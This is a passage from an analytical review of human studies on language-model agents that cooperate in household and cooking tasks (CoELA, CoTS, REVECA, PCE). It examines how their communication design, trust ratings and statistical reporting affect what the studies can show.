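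Neither precaution removes the effect of learning during the study. Suppose each trial takes a participant two steps fewer than the one before. A condition tested in the participant's last two trials would then look 16 steps faster than if it had been tested in the first two. That is almost as much as the 18 steps that two agents saved when CoELA replaced the planner in the runs without people. If the researchers always put CoELA last, this learning would have given it an unfair advantage.

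The order could also affect the ratings. A participant who has just worked with a talkative Bob may find the silent one frustrating, whereas someone who starts with the silent one has nothing to compare him with. In the trust question, participants also say whether they would rather work alone, which they can answer from experience only if they have already done a trial alone.

The participants came from the researchers' social network, though they did not know the details of the method. Friends and colleagues may rate everything generously, which would raise all three agents' scores without creating a gap between them. A bigger concern is that participants could probably guess which Bob was the new agent, since one wrote fluent English, one sent lists of numbered cabinets and one said nothing. Someone who wanted the study to succeed might have unintentionally favoured the fluent one.

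CoELA's high score does not seem to depend entirely on this group. *Collaborative Tree Search for Enhancing Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports a human test by a different research team, in which eight participants gave CoELA an average of 6.0 for trust. They did not rate a silent version, so their scores cannot confirm the gap between CoELA and its silent version.

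## CoTS and a change in the person's role

The second set of CoELA ratings comes from *Collaborative Tree Search for Enhancing Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration*, which Zu, Lin and colleagues presented in 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. They were testing their own agent, CoTS (collaborative tree search), and used CoELA for comparison. Participants needed fewer steps with CoTS than with CoELA and rated it higher for communication, helpfulness and trust. But their job was also different, because GPT-4 made the plans and the person only commented on them and judged how good they were.

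### How two agents search for a plan

Two CoELA agents can exchange messages, but each decides for itself what to do next. In RoCo, another earlier framework, the agents first discuss and agree on a joint plan. A single discussion can end in a poor plan, such as sending both agents to search the same room, so CoTS tries several versions of the discussion and keeps the most promising plan.

The planner, an agent called Alice, proposes up to three steps for both characters and sends the plan to the critic, Bob. Bob suggests changes and rates how well the plan divides the work and how well it accounts for distances. CoTS combines the two ratings into a reward between 0 and 1. Alice can then draft several revisions of the same plan, each of which starts a new branch of the tree.

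In one example, the pair had to carry phones, purses and other objects to a bed. Alice's first plan earned a reward of 0.4, and Bob suggested that they search different rooms. Her second plan, in which she went to the bedroom while he picked up an iPhone, earned 0.7. Bob pointed out that she could first pick up a computer mouse in the room she was in, and that another room was closer than the bedroom. Her third plan included both changes and earned 0.9.

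CoTS chooses which plan to develop further by calculating a score for each one:

score = *V* + *w* × √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

*V* is the average reward in that branch, *N* is the number of times CoTS has visited the plan, and *N*ₚ is the number of visits to the plan it grew from. The constant *w* sets how much CoTS favours branches it has neglected. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and CoTS has made five visits, four to a plan with an average reward of 0.7 and one to a plan with a reward of 0.5:

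0.7 + 0.5 × √(ln 5 / 4) ≈ 1.02

0.5 + 0.5 × √(ln 5 / 1) ≈ 1.13

CoTS would develop the second plan next, although its reward is lower, because it has barely explored it.

CoTS uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use. Such programs usually estimate how good a move is by simulating what happens afterwards. CoTS asks the language model for a rating instead, which avoids the simulation but means the reward is based on the model's rating of an untested plan. Zu and colleagues found that simply asking for a rating produced vague and rather random answers that often disagreed with human judgement, so they wrote a description for each point on the scale.

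Whenever an agent makes progress, an evaluator rates from 1 to 5 how much sense the plan still makes, and CoTS searches for a new plan unless the rating is above a threshold, such as 3. In one case, Alice had found a loaf of bread that the pair needed, but the plan was for her to leave for the kitchen. The evaluator gave the plan a 2, so CoTS searched for a new one. Without this check, the agents might replan after every discovery, which could redirect Bob just as he was about to deliver two objects.

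Zu and colleagues tested these parts separately in the second environment from the CoELA study, where characters carry objects to a bed. Two CoTS agents delivered 93% of the objects. They delivered 88% without the branches and 90% without the evaluator. In C-WAH, two CoTS agents took 49 steps, compared with 57 for two CoELA agents. The researchers took the figure of 57 from the CoELA paper, so part of the difference may come from chance or changes in the set-up.

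### A better partner or an easier job

In CoELA's study, the participant controlled Alice and chose where to search. In the CoTS test, the participant controlled Bob, and GPT-4 controlled Alice, the planner, who has to write and revise instructions for both characters. Zu and colleagues considered planning in such an environment too "challenging and time-consuming for humans".

Eight participants took part, with these average results:

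| | CoELA | CoTS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 48 | 43 | −5 |
| Communication (out of 7) | 5.7 | 6.3 | +0.6 |
| Helpfulness (out of 7) | 5.4 | 6.1 | +0.7 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 |

Participants may have rated CoTS higher because it planned better or because they preferred the easier job. The researchers attribute its higher rating for helpfulness to faster completion and to CoTS doing the complex planning while the person only had to give feedback. They attribute the higher trust mainly to CoTS taking people's suggestions into account. Someone who suggests a change and then sees it in the next plan may trust CoTS more, even if the change makes no difference to the result.

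An easier job is arguably a benefit, since many people would be glad if a household assistant worked out who should search which room. But a much simpler agent could offer the same benefit by proposing one plan and asking for comments, without any tree search. The study needed that agent as a third condition. If participants had rated it as highly as CoTS, the change of role would have been enough to explain the improvement, whereas a remaining preference for CoTS could have been credited to the search.

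Being the critic could also have lowered the ratings. Some people would rather carry out the task themselves than review plans, and reading and judging several proposals takes effort that the step count doesn't measure. So it is unclear whether the role helped CoTS, or by how much.

The role also affects the step counts. Zu and colleagues do not say whether participants moved Bob around the home themselves or only commented while a program moved him. If a program moved him, part of the five-step difference could come from replacing a person, who may search slowly or misclick, with software. They also do not say whether each message in the discussion used a step, as messages normally do in C-WAH. CoTS was also faster in the runs without people, which offers some support for the planning itself, but those runs cannot explain why people rated it higher.

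### The same labels with different meanings

Zu and colleagues used the same three labels as the CoELA study, and their participants also answered on a scale from 1 to 7. But they defined the criteria differently:

| Criterion | What CoELA's question asked about | How the CoTS paper defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Whether Bob understood messages or shared useful information | Clear language, understanding of the person's needs, natural conversation and a reasonable number of messages |
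| Helpfulness | Whether Bob helped to achieve the goal faster | Useful, practical dialogue that reduces the person's mental effort |
| Trust | Whether the person would feel safe with Bob or prefer to work alone | Accurate and reliable answers, well-founded decisions, and professional and specific information |

The definition of helpfulness changed the most. Suppose Bob says nothing but brings four of the five objects to the table. He helped achieve the goal faster, so he would do well on Zhang and colleagues' question, but he would do badly under the CoTS definition because he contributed no dialogue.

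The new CoTS definition of trust is closer to a judgement of competence and leaves out whether the person would rather work alone. It also suits CoTS particularly well, because an agent that presents detailed plans has more chances to sound specific and professional than one that sends short updates.

The paper does not give the exact questions or say whether participants read these definitions. They may have answered CoELA's original questions, with the definitions added later to interpret the results. Either way, the two studies' ratings are not comparable. CoELA's average trust rating was 0.3 points lower here than in its own study, but the difference could come from the wording, the participants or their role.

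### An average that eight ratings cannot produce

The account of the human test omits several details that readers need to judge the differences:

- how much the ratings varied between participants
- whether the researchers ran any statistical tests
- whether each participant tried both agents, and in what order
- how many ratings each average includes

Zu and colleagues describe the efficiency with CoTS as "significantly higher" but give no test result. The differences in ratings are also small. If each of the eight participants rated each agent once, a gap of 0.4 in average trust would total 3.2 points (0.4 × 8). Three people choosing a 7 instead of a 6 would account for almost all of it.

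The number of ratings is unclear because one of the averages does not fit eight whole-number answers. CoELA's average for communication is 5.7. Eight ratings that add up to 45 or 46 give the two closest possible averages:

45 / 8 = 5.625, which rounds to 5.6

46 / 8 = 5.75, which rounds to 5.8

Eight whole-number ratings cannot average 5.7 with normal rounding, because a total of 45 gives 5.625, which rounds to 5.6, and a total of 46 gives 5.75, which rounds to 5.8. The other five averages are possible. For example, CoELA's 5.4 for helpfulness could be 43 / 8 = 5.375.

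A different rounding rule applied to every average does not solve the problem. Cutting off the extra digits would turn 5.75 into 5.7, but then eight ratings could not produce the 5.4 or 6.4 in the same table. Always rounding up would turn 5.625 into 5.7 but make the 6.1 impossible.

The mismatch could have several explanations. Participants may have rated each agent more than once, as they did in the CoELA study. For example, sixteen ratings totaling 91 average 5.69, which rounds to 5.7. One person may have skipped the question, since seven ratings totaling 40 average 5.71. Someone may have answered 5.5, or the researchers may have made a typo. None of these would change the overall result much, and the mismatch is no reason to suspect misconduct.

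This check is called GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. *The GRIM Test* introduced it and applied it to recent psychology articles from leading journals. Of the 71 articles that could be checked, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average. Averages with one decimal place reveal a problem only when there are fewer than ten ratings, because ten or more can produce any such value. With eight ratings, an average can't end in .2 or .7.

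Small studies should report the number of ratings next to each average, and preferably the ratings themselves. If each of the eight participants rated both agents once on all three criteria, the full list would contain only 48 numbers. Readers could use it to check the averages, see how much people disagreed and run their own tests.

### Later comparisons without people

Seo and colleagues, who developed PCE, reran CoTS and CoELA for their 2026 paper, using pairs of AI agents in C-WAH. Zu and colleagues had used GPT-4 there, but Seo and colleagues used three other backbone models: GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and GPT-OSS:20B and Gemma3:4B, which anyone can download.

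| Backbone model | CoELA steps | CoTS steps | CoELA messages | CoTS messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.4 | 64.0 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-OSS:20B | 72.7 | 65.3 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemma3:4B | 77.2 | 72.3 | 9.5 | 4.0 |

On average, CoTS took 3.6 more steps than CoELA with GPT-4o mini but fewer steps with the other two models. Seo and colleagues report no measure of spread, so the 3.6-step difference could be chance. They had an interest in showing that PCE beat both agents, which it did, but no obvious reason to favour CoELA over CoTS.

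They explain that CoTS plans several steps ahead, but these plans often become invalid when the agents know little about the home, so the agents have to plan again. This could explain why CoTS did not do better overall, but not why its advantage depended on the model. Zu and colleagues had warned that CoTS relies on its language model's reasoning ability. Yet CoTS beat CoELA with Gemma3:4B, where both agents were slowest, and lost to it with GPT-4o mini, where both were fastest.

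A second team, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), also found CoTS slower with GPT-4o mini. Their paper, *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, used a modified version of C-WAH that measures time in simulated seconds instead of steps. On ordinary tasks, CoTS took 125 seconds and CoELA took 107, and both finished 99.3% of the tasks in time. Sending a 500-character message took only a fifth of a second in this version, so messaging time can explain little of the gap.

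Cai and colleagues also created tasks in which some objects needed two characters to carry them. The agents discovered this only by trying to pick the objects up. CoELA completed 84% of these tasks within the 200-second limit, while CoTS completed only 43%. This discovery can disrupt a plan that has already given each character separate errands, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the failures.

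CoTS did better in the environment where characters carry objects to a bed. In the runs by Seo and colleagues, it delivered more objects than CoELA with all three models. With GPT-4o mini, it delivered 75% of the objects, compared with 62.5% for CoELA. Planning ahead may help more in this environment, which has ten objects to deliver and containers that hold three each, than in C-WAH, where a goal has at most five sub-goals. But the planning meant that CoTS processed far more text, about 411,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) per task with GPT-4o mini, compared with about 113,000 for CoELA.

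Newer agents have since outperformed both in C-WAH. PCE took 42.8 steps with GPT-4o mini. Li, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Grounded in Imagination* that their agent, BeliefAct, completed every task in fewer steps than the agents they compared it with. BeliefAct keeps a list of open questions about the home, such as where an object might be, and updates the likely answers as it searches.

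These later runs did not involve people, so they don't show whether participants would still prefer CoTS to CoELA with a different model. Frequent replanning could matter more to a person than the step count suggests, because each new plan gives the critic another set of proposals to read and judge. That job seemed easy with GPT-4 but could become tiresome with a model whose plans keep failing.

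## REVECA and PCE vary how much the agent talks

In the CoTS test, the participant's job changed along with the agent. Two other studies, the first of REVECA and the second of PCE, kept the job the same and changed how often the agent sent messages. Four of the five people who built PCE had also worked on REVECA, so the second study is a follow-up rather than an independent check. Both studies used C-WAH, twelve participants and similar rating questions. Both included one version of the agent that never sent messages and another that had to send one before every action.

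### When REVECA asks a question

*LLM-Based Cooperative Agents Using Information Relevance and Plan Validation* (Seo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of REVECA that ran on GPT-3.5. The revised version that the team presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 ran on GPT-4o mini.

REVECA is designed to keep agents from acting on outdated information. Suppose Alice saw a cupcake in the kitchen, left, and now plans to go back for it. Before she sets off, the language model uses what she knows about Bob's position and messages since she last saw the cupcake to predict where he has been and whether he is likely to have picked it up. If he probably hasn't, Alice goes without asking. Otherwise she asks him, and she drops the plan if he confirms that he took it.

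REVECA also sends a message at the start of a task, when it answers a question from its partner, and when it completes a sub-goal. Ordinary code writes a basic message in each case, and the language model rewords it to sound more natural.

The prediction about Bob depends on Seo and colleagues' assumption that the partner never passes up an object the pair needs. This assumption suits software better than people. A participant might walk past the cupcake because she didn't notice it or wanted to search another room first. REVECA could then ask her about an object she never touched.

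When two REVECA agents worked together, checking plans this way saved little time. They averaged 44.2 steps with the check and 45.8 without it. The researchers also tried making each agent share, before every action, everything it had seen. This took 45.5 steps, only 1.3 more than normal REVECA, even though each message uses up a step. This may be because a single action, such as going to another room, can take many steps. With 20 irrelevant objects added to the home, constant sharing was 1.3 steps faster than normal REVECA.

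Constant communication barely worsened these step counts. Seo and colleagues argued that it would still be a bad way to work with people, citing their human study as support.

### How PCE weighs a message against an action

PCE stands for Planner-Composer-Evaluator, after the three parts that choose its next action. The planner proposes an action and writes out its reasoning, which usually contains guesses, for example that a nearby cabinet might hold something useful. The composer arranges these guesses into a tree of yes-or-no questions up to three levels deep. Each branch ends in an action, which can be a message. The evaluator scores the branches, and PCE takes the action at the end of the highest-scoring one.

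In an example from PCE's prompts, Alice is in the bathroom and needs three forks for the dishwasher. If the bathroom cabinet contains a fork, she should check the cabinet. If it doesn't, but Bob has already taken a fork from there, she should ask him. If neither is true, she should consider the kitchen.

Seo and colleagues calculate the score of a branch as follows:

*U* = *L* × *G* − *λ* × *C*

*L* is the likelihood that the guesses on the branch are correct, and *G* is how much the action would advance the goal if they are. *C* is the cost of the action, which depends on distance for a movement and length for a message. All three range from 0 to 1. The weight *λ* sets how much the cost matters and defaults to 1.

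Here is how the scores might look for Alice, with invented numbers:

| Action | Likelihood | Gain | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the bathroom cabinet | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Ask Bob if he took a fork from it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Alice would check the cabinet, which is close and fairly likely to hold a fork. But if she had just seen Bob leave the bathroom, the likelihood that he took a fork might rise to 0.6, and the likelihood that one is still in the cabinet might fall to 0.1. The message would then score 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.25 and the cabinet would score 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.15 = −0.06, so she would ask Bob instead.

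The evaluator's estimates are rough. Four experts scored branches from 1 to 5 for likelihood, gain and cost, and the evaluator's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.91, 1.10 and 0.88 points, respectively. Seo and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, but an evaluator that always gave a 3 would have been off by an average of only 1.2 points if the experts had used all five scores equally often. Still, the evaluator seems to help, since two PCE agents took 42.8 steps with it and 47.3 without it.

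When the researchers halved the penalty on message length, the average number of steps rose from 42.8 to 48.6, which they attribute to too much communication. With the default penalty, the two agents sent an average of 1.7 messages per task, compared with 6.0 for REVECA agents in the same set of runs.

PCE's cost formula counts the distance the agent walks and the length of its message, but not the participant's effort in reading it. It assigns a question the same cost whether she is idle or planning her next moves. The formula can therefore limit interruptions only indirectly, by making PCE send fewer messages overall.

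### REVECA's ratings

Twelve people, nine men and three women with an average age of 23.67, took part in the REVECA study. Each of them worked with four partner agents:

- REVECA.
- REVECA with a question before every action, which the researchers called "always ask".
- REVECA without communication.
- CoELA.

Participants completed five sub-goals with each agent and then rated it from 1 to 7. This design avoids two weaknesses of the CoELA study. Every participant tried every agent and rated each one once, so no one's opinion counted more than once in a comparison.

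The questions were similar to those in the later PCE study, but three of the four changed slightly:

| Rating | What the REVECA study asked | What the PCE study asked |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Whether the agent responded appropriately to the person's intentions | Whether the agent's actions were appropriate to the person's intentions |
| Usefulness | Whether the interaction helped to achieve the goal | Whether the agent was helpful in the collaboration |
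| Efficiency | Whether the agent's performance helped to achieve the goal quickly | Whether the agent's performance helped to achieve the goal efficiently |
| Trust | Whether the person felt a sense of trust with the agent | The same |

In the REVECA study, participants skipped the questions on appropriateness and usefulness for the silent agent because they had no interaction to judge. PCE solved this problem by asking about the agent's actions and help instead, so only the PCE study can show whether silence affects those two ratings.

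REVECA had the highest average rating on every question. Seo and colleagues show the averages in a bar chart without printing the values, so readers can only estimate the size of the differences. Their supplement reports paired t-tests, which compare each person's ratings of two agents. The tests compare REVECA with CoELA on four questions, with "always ask" on four and with the silent version on two. Nine of these ten differences were significant, before any correction for the number of tests. REVECA did not score significantly higher than "always ask" on appropriateness.

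That exception may make sense because an agent that keeps asking questions can still respond well to what the person wants, so a participant might find it appropriate but annoying. In interviews, participants described the repeated questions as disruptive, demotivating, and often barely relevant to what they were doing. They also found the silent version hard to trust because they could not tell what it was doing or what situation it was in.

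REVECA also came first on all four questions in the 2024 version of the study, which had only five participants. Neither version gives step counts for the trials with people, so it is unclear whether participants rated "always ask" lower for efficiency because it actually slowed them down or because the constant questions made the work feel slow.

### PCE with people

The PCE study counted steps. Its twelve participants (eight men and four women, average age 26.8) worked with three versions of PCE: the normal one, one without messages, and one that had to send a message before each physical action. All three ran on GPT-4o mini.

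Normal PCE had the highest average rating on every question and took the fewest steps. Seo and colleagues found that the ratings did not follow a bell curve, so they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead of a t-test.

| Version | Average steps | Ratings significantly lower than for normal PCE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal PCE | 72.42 | |
| No messages | 75.67 | Trust, appropriateness |
| A message before every action | 114.25 | Usefulness, efficiency |

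Losing messages cost 3.25 steps on average, or about 4%. Seo and colleagues describe this as "substantially more steps", but it could easily be chance. All three averages are consistent with one run per participant in each condition:

869 / 12 ≈ 72.42

908 / 12 ≈ 75.67

1,371 / 12 = 114.25

If each participant did one run per condition, participants together took only 39 more steps without messages than with them. Two or three people searching the wrong room first could account for that. The researchers report no statistical test for the steps. They also do not give the order in which participants tried the versions, and a little practice could change an average by three steps.

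Forced messages added almost 42 steps per run, or 58%. On the same assumption, that is 502 extra steps across the panel. No run can last longer than 250 steps, so at least three participants must have been slower with forced messages, and probably most were. This difference is much harder to attribute to chance, although a statistical test would still have been useful.

The participants' comments match the ratings. One said the silent agent made it "difficult to know what it was doing". Another called the silence convenient in some ways. One participant said of the version with forced messages, "my workflow was constantly interrupted", and another found it easier to divide up the work but harder to concentrate.

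These comments suggest why silence could lower trust without adding many steps. A participant who hears nothing from Bob can keep searching, so the team loses little time, but she has to guess whether he is doing his share.

Without messages, Bob also could not answer questions. If a participant asked where the forks were, the agent's silence might seem rude as well as unhelpful. Normal PCE is prompted to answer questions directly and politely, and one participant praised it for answering kindly. Trust could therefore have dropped because of missing updates, unanswered questions or a lack of good manners. A fourth version that answered questions but never started a conversation would have helped to separate these explanations.

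The conference slides by Seo and colleagues print the questionnaire's efficiency question under both "usefulness" and "efficiency". This is probably a copying mistake, since the paper gives two different questions. If participants had answered the same question twice, the two significant results for forced messages would count as one finding.

### A difference that is not significant

The PCE results seem to show that silence damages trust and too much talking damages efficiency. The study does not support the conclusion that constant messages have no effect on trust, or that people find a silent agent no less efficient.

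With twelve participants, a large difference may not be statistically significant. Suppose people rate an agent that talks constantly one point lower for trust, on average, than a quieter one, and the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points. A paired t-test would give a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of average differences reasonably compatible with the data, would run from a 0.3-point gain in trust to a 2.3-point loss. The true effect could be zero or larger than the gap in trust between the two versions of CoELA.

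The REVECA study is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its participants rated the agent that always asked significantly lower for trust, and the silent agent significantly lower for efficiency. Someone who read only the PCE results might rule out both effects.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. REVECA's repeated questions may have been more irritating than PCE's forced messages, or the two panels may have differed by chance. The choice of test could also matter, since a t-test and a signed-rank test can give different answers for the same twelve people. Both studies support the view that people prefer an agent that sends some messages to one that sends none or sends them constantly, but the evidence on which rating drops most is weaker.

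The researchers would need to compare the silent and constantly talking versions directly to show that silence harms trust more. Finding that only one version differs significantly from normal PCE doesn't show this, because the two effects could still be similar in size. For example, silence might lower trust by 1.2 points and constant talking by 1.0, with only the first result reaching significance.

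### Comparing an agent with versions of itself

Participants in the PCE study worked only with PCE and its ablations, which are versions with one part removed or changed. Seo and colleagues compared PCE with other agents only in runs without people. In those runs, a pair of REVECA agents using GPT-4o mini took 46.8 steps, four more than a pair of PCE agents. It is unknown whether people would prefer PCE to REVECA, which also tries to limit its questions.

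People preferred REVECA to CoELA, but the reason could have been its messages, planning or memory, since the two agents differ in all of these. The PCE ablation compares three versions with the same basic design, so a difference in trust is easier to attribute to communication.

But the PCE study compared PCE only with agents that sent either no messages or one before every action. The results show that a moderate number of messages works better than either extreme, but not that PCE's formula picks the right moments. A much simpler rule, such as reporting each completed sub-goal, might have earned the same ratings. A stronger test would include a version that sends as many messages as PCE but at random moments. If participants rated it equally highly, the number of messages would matter more than the weighing of likelihood, gain and cost.

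How good an agent looks can also depend on what it is compared with. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people worked with a language-model agent that inferred their goal, a version without goal inference, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. People's trust in the full agent averaged 84.9 out of 100, compared with 81.1 for the version without goal inference and 57.1 for the reinforcement-learning agent.

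The smaller gap shows what goal inference might contribute. Most of the larger gap probably reflects how poor the reinforcement-learning agent was, since only one participant completed the task with it. Comparing PCE with its own silent version is a fairly demanding test because the silent version is still a competent partner. The version with forced messages is easier to outperform, since few designers would make an agent speak before every action.

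### Why people took more steps than agents

A person working with PCE needed 72.4 steps on average, compared with 42.8 for two PCE agents. This gap of about 30 steps is far larger than the differences between most of the agents in C-WAH. It doesn't necessarily mean that people are bad at the tasks, because in the CoTS test, teams with a person were faster than pairs of agents, by 6 steps with CoTS and 9 with CoELA.

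Several differences could explain why people did worse with PCE. PCE's memory calculates how far each character is from each object and adds those distances to the list of actions. Participants had the same observations and choices as the agent, but if their screen did not show the distances, they had to estimate them. They may also have chosen less efficient routes or misunderstood the menus. The agents' average covers all ten C-WAH tasks, while each participant may have done only one task with each version. A step count from two agents is therefore a poor prediction of how long a person will take.

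Runs without people may still be useful for ranking agents. Seo and colleagues tested a silent pair of PCE agents and a pair that tried to settle every uncertainty by communicating before they acted:

| How PCE communicated | Steps for two agents | Steps for a person and an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 42.8 | 72.4 |
| Not at all | 45.4 | 75.7 |
| Much more than normal | 46.7 | 114.3 |

The order is the same in both columns, and in each, tasks took about three more steps without messages. In the CoELA study, by contrast, losing messages seemed to matter more when the agent worked with a person. PCE may depend less on conversation because it sends so few messages.

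Extra communication added 4 steps when two agents worked together and 42 when an agent worked with a person. Differences between the two conditions probably explain some of this gap. The two agents stopped talking once they had nothing more to learn from each other, and they sent an average of 4.8 messages per task. With a person, the agent had to send a message before each physical action, even if it had nothing useful to ask.

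The rest could come from how people respond to messages. Every reply uses up one of the participant's steps, and an interruption can make her forget which cabinet she was about to open. An agent is given its goal, its recent actions and the latest messages each time it plans, so a question does not make it lose track of the task. Designers who tested only pairs of agents could therefore miss most of the burden of a talkative partner. In the early GPT-3.5 runs, Seo and colleagues found that asking before every action saved two REVECA agents 2 steps on average, the opposite of the effect forced messages had on people working with PCE.

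## Two studies that measure trust in different ways

Participants in the REVECA and PCE studies rated whether they felt a sense of trust with the agent, and had to decide for themselves what that meant. Researchers who study automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers, have spent decades defining trust and writing questionnaires to measure it. Two studies outside C-WAH show how much the choice of questions matters. The first, of a cooking game, asked a single question about trust. The second, of a building task with a robot arm, gave people a published questionnaire before they met the robot and again after each condition.

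### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, and trustworthiness is how much the agent deserves that trust.

Suppose Bob tells a participant that he has searched the bedroom. She trusts him if she believes him, and relies on him if she skips the bedroom. Whether he is trustworthy depends on how well he searched. She might trust Bob but look in anyway because she is walking past, or doubt him but skip the room because time is running out.

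Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so risked losing the benefits. A higher trust rating is therefore an improvement only if the agent performs well enough to justify it, and a 7 for trust would be too high if Bob overlooked half the forks.

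Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, argue that trust means little when nothing can go wrong. Vulnerability is hard to create in a simulated home, where a participant can lose little more than a few steps. Frederiksen (2026), in *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI*, had 20 people connect real wires with guidance from an AI system, which they rated 4.87 out of 7 for trust and competence. An earlier group of 70 people did a virtual version of the task online and rated the system 5.74. Frederiksen suggests that mistakes with real wires seemed more serious. The two groups were different people, so this is only a hint that ratings from simulations may be too high.

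### Four cooking partners

*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Shrutika and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the video game Overcooked. A person and an AI-controlled chef share a kitchen, fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it. A correct soup earns 53 points, and a soup with mistakes earns part of that.

The researchers compared four partner agents:

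| Agent | When it communicates |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Never |
| Passive | Only when the participant makes a request |
| Active | In response to the participant, and with its own suggestions about every 20 seconds |
| Superactive | Continuously, with guidance on every subtask |

Sixteen people aged 23 to 33 took part, and 13 of them already knew about language models. After practising with all four agents, each participant played with every agent on an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen layout. Each person played 12 one-minute trials in random order, for a total of 192 trials. In the hard layout, the chefs could easily block each other's way, and they needed both onions and tomatoes.

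Teams averaged 53.6 points on the easy layout (about one correct soup per minute), 30.6 on the medium layout and 27.3 on the hard one. The passive agent did best on the easy layout, the superactive agent overtook it on the medium one, and the active agent did best on the hard one. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent advice distracted people on the easy layout. On the hard layout, the superactive agent's advice was often not good enough to be worth reading.

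The game paused while participants discussed strategy with the agent, so talking used none of the 60 seconds, but in C-WAH every message uses up a step. Because of the pause, the game's scores probably understate how much a talkative partner would slow the work in a kitchen where food keeps cooking during the conversation.

The paper gives two conflicting scores for the passive agent on the easy layout, 83.6 and "close to 40". The higher figure is more plausible given the overall average of 53.6. If all four agents had equal numbers of trials, a score of 83.6 for the passive agent means the other three averaged 43.6. With a score of 40, the others would have averaged 58.1, and the passive agent could not have been the best.

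Participants sometimes preferred an agent that scored lower. On the easy layout, more than half preferred the inactive agent, although it had the lowest scores. In another comparison, 56% preferred the passive agent and nobody preferred the superactive one, although the superactive agent's teams scored almost twice as much.

Satisfaction correlated strongly with how engaged people felt (0.93, p = 0.00275). Liu and colleagues conclude that engagement causes satisfaction, but a correlation cannot establish that, since a trial that went well could raise both. The p-value is consistent with only seven data points, probably the average satisfaction at each of the seven engagement levels. The same correlation across 192 separate trials would give a far smaller p-value. Averaging removes the differences between people, so the link for any one participant is probably much weaker.

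### When 7 means "very untrustworthy"

Liu and colleagues report that ratings of the agent's intelligence rose steadily from the inactive agent to the superactive one, and trust followed a similar trend. This is surprising because, in one comparison, nobody preferred the superactive agent.

The trust result is harder to interpret because the questionnaire in the paper's appendix reverses the trust scale. Satisfaction runs from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 7 (very satisfied), and intelligence also runs from bad to good, but trust runs from 1 (very trustworthy) to 7 (very untrustworthy). Survey researchers often include reversed items like this to catch people who choose the same number for every question. Before averaging, they have to flip the answers, which on a seven-point scale means subtracting each one from 8.

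Mistakes can happen in two places. The researchers may forget to flip the answers, or participants may not notice that the scale has changed direction. Suppose 16 people think a talkative agent deserves a 6 for trust and a silent one a 3. On the reversed scale, they should choose 2 and 5. If four of them don't notice and choose 6 and 3, the averages after flipping are:

Talkative agent: (12 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 16 = 5

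Silent agent: (12 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 16 = 3.5

The measured gap is 1.5 points, half the real gap of 3. If the researchers also forgot to flip the answers, the averages would be 3 and 4.5, and the silent agent would seem more trusted. If half the panel misread the scale, the gap would disappear.

Misreading also makes people appear to disagree. In this example everyone has the same opinion of the talkative agent, yet the standard deviation of its flipped ratings is 1.7, compared with 0.9 for the silent agent, whose rating is closer to the middle of the scale. Liu and colleagues found that trust ratings varied more for the more talkative agents, which they attribute to individual preferences. Their explanation may well be right, though, because ratings of intelligence showed the same pattern and that question ran in the usual direction.

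Participants may not have seen a reversed question. In the results, Liu and colleagues describe the trust scale as running from "very untrustworthy" to "very trustworthy", and they do not mention flipping any answers. The simplest explanation is a mistake in the appendix, which also refers to "three different agents" when there were four. It would also be odd if people had found the talkative agents more intelligent but less trustworthy.

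But people's preferences conflict with the trust ratings, since nobody chose the superactive agent in that comparison. If the researchers used the reversed question and forgot to flip the answers, that agent was the least trusted, which would help explain people's choices. The original survey form and the individual answers would show whether this happened. Without them, the study is weak evidence that frequent messages build trust.

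Researchers can sometimes correct this kind of error. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Human Computation*, describe online workers who ticked "junk mail" when they should have ticked "normal mail". Researchers knew the correct answers to some questions, so they could identify these workers and reverse their answers. But there is no correct answer to how much someone trusts an agent, and when researchers ask only one question about trust, they have no second answer to compare with the first.

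### A robot that has to guess its partner's goal

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* describes the study with the robot arm, a pilot with five graduate students. The task came from La Boca, a game in which two players sit on opposite sides of a small grid and build one structure from coloured pieces. Each player has a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. The finished structure has to match both pictures.

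The full version of the robot's software used a language model to estimate which picture the person had. It started with four possibilities at 25% each. For each picture, the model predicted what a person with that goal would do, then compared the predictions with the person's actual moves. Suppose a move has a probability of 0.6 under the first picture and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under the others. The probability of the first picture then doubles:

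0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5

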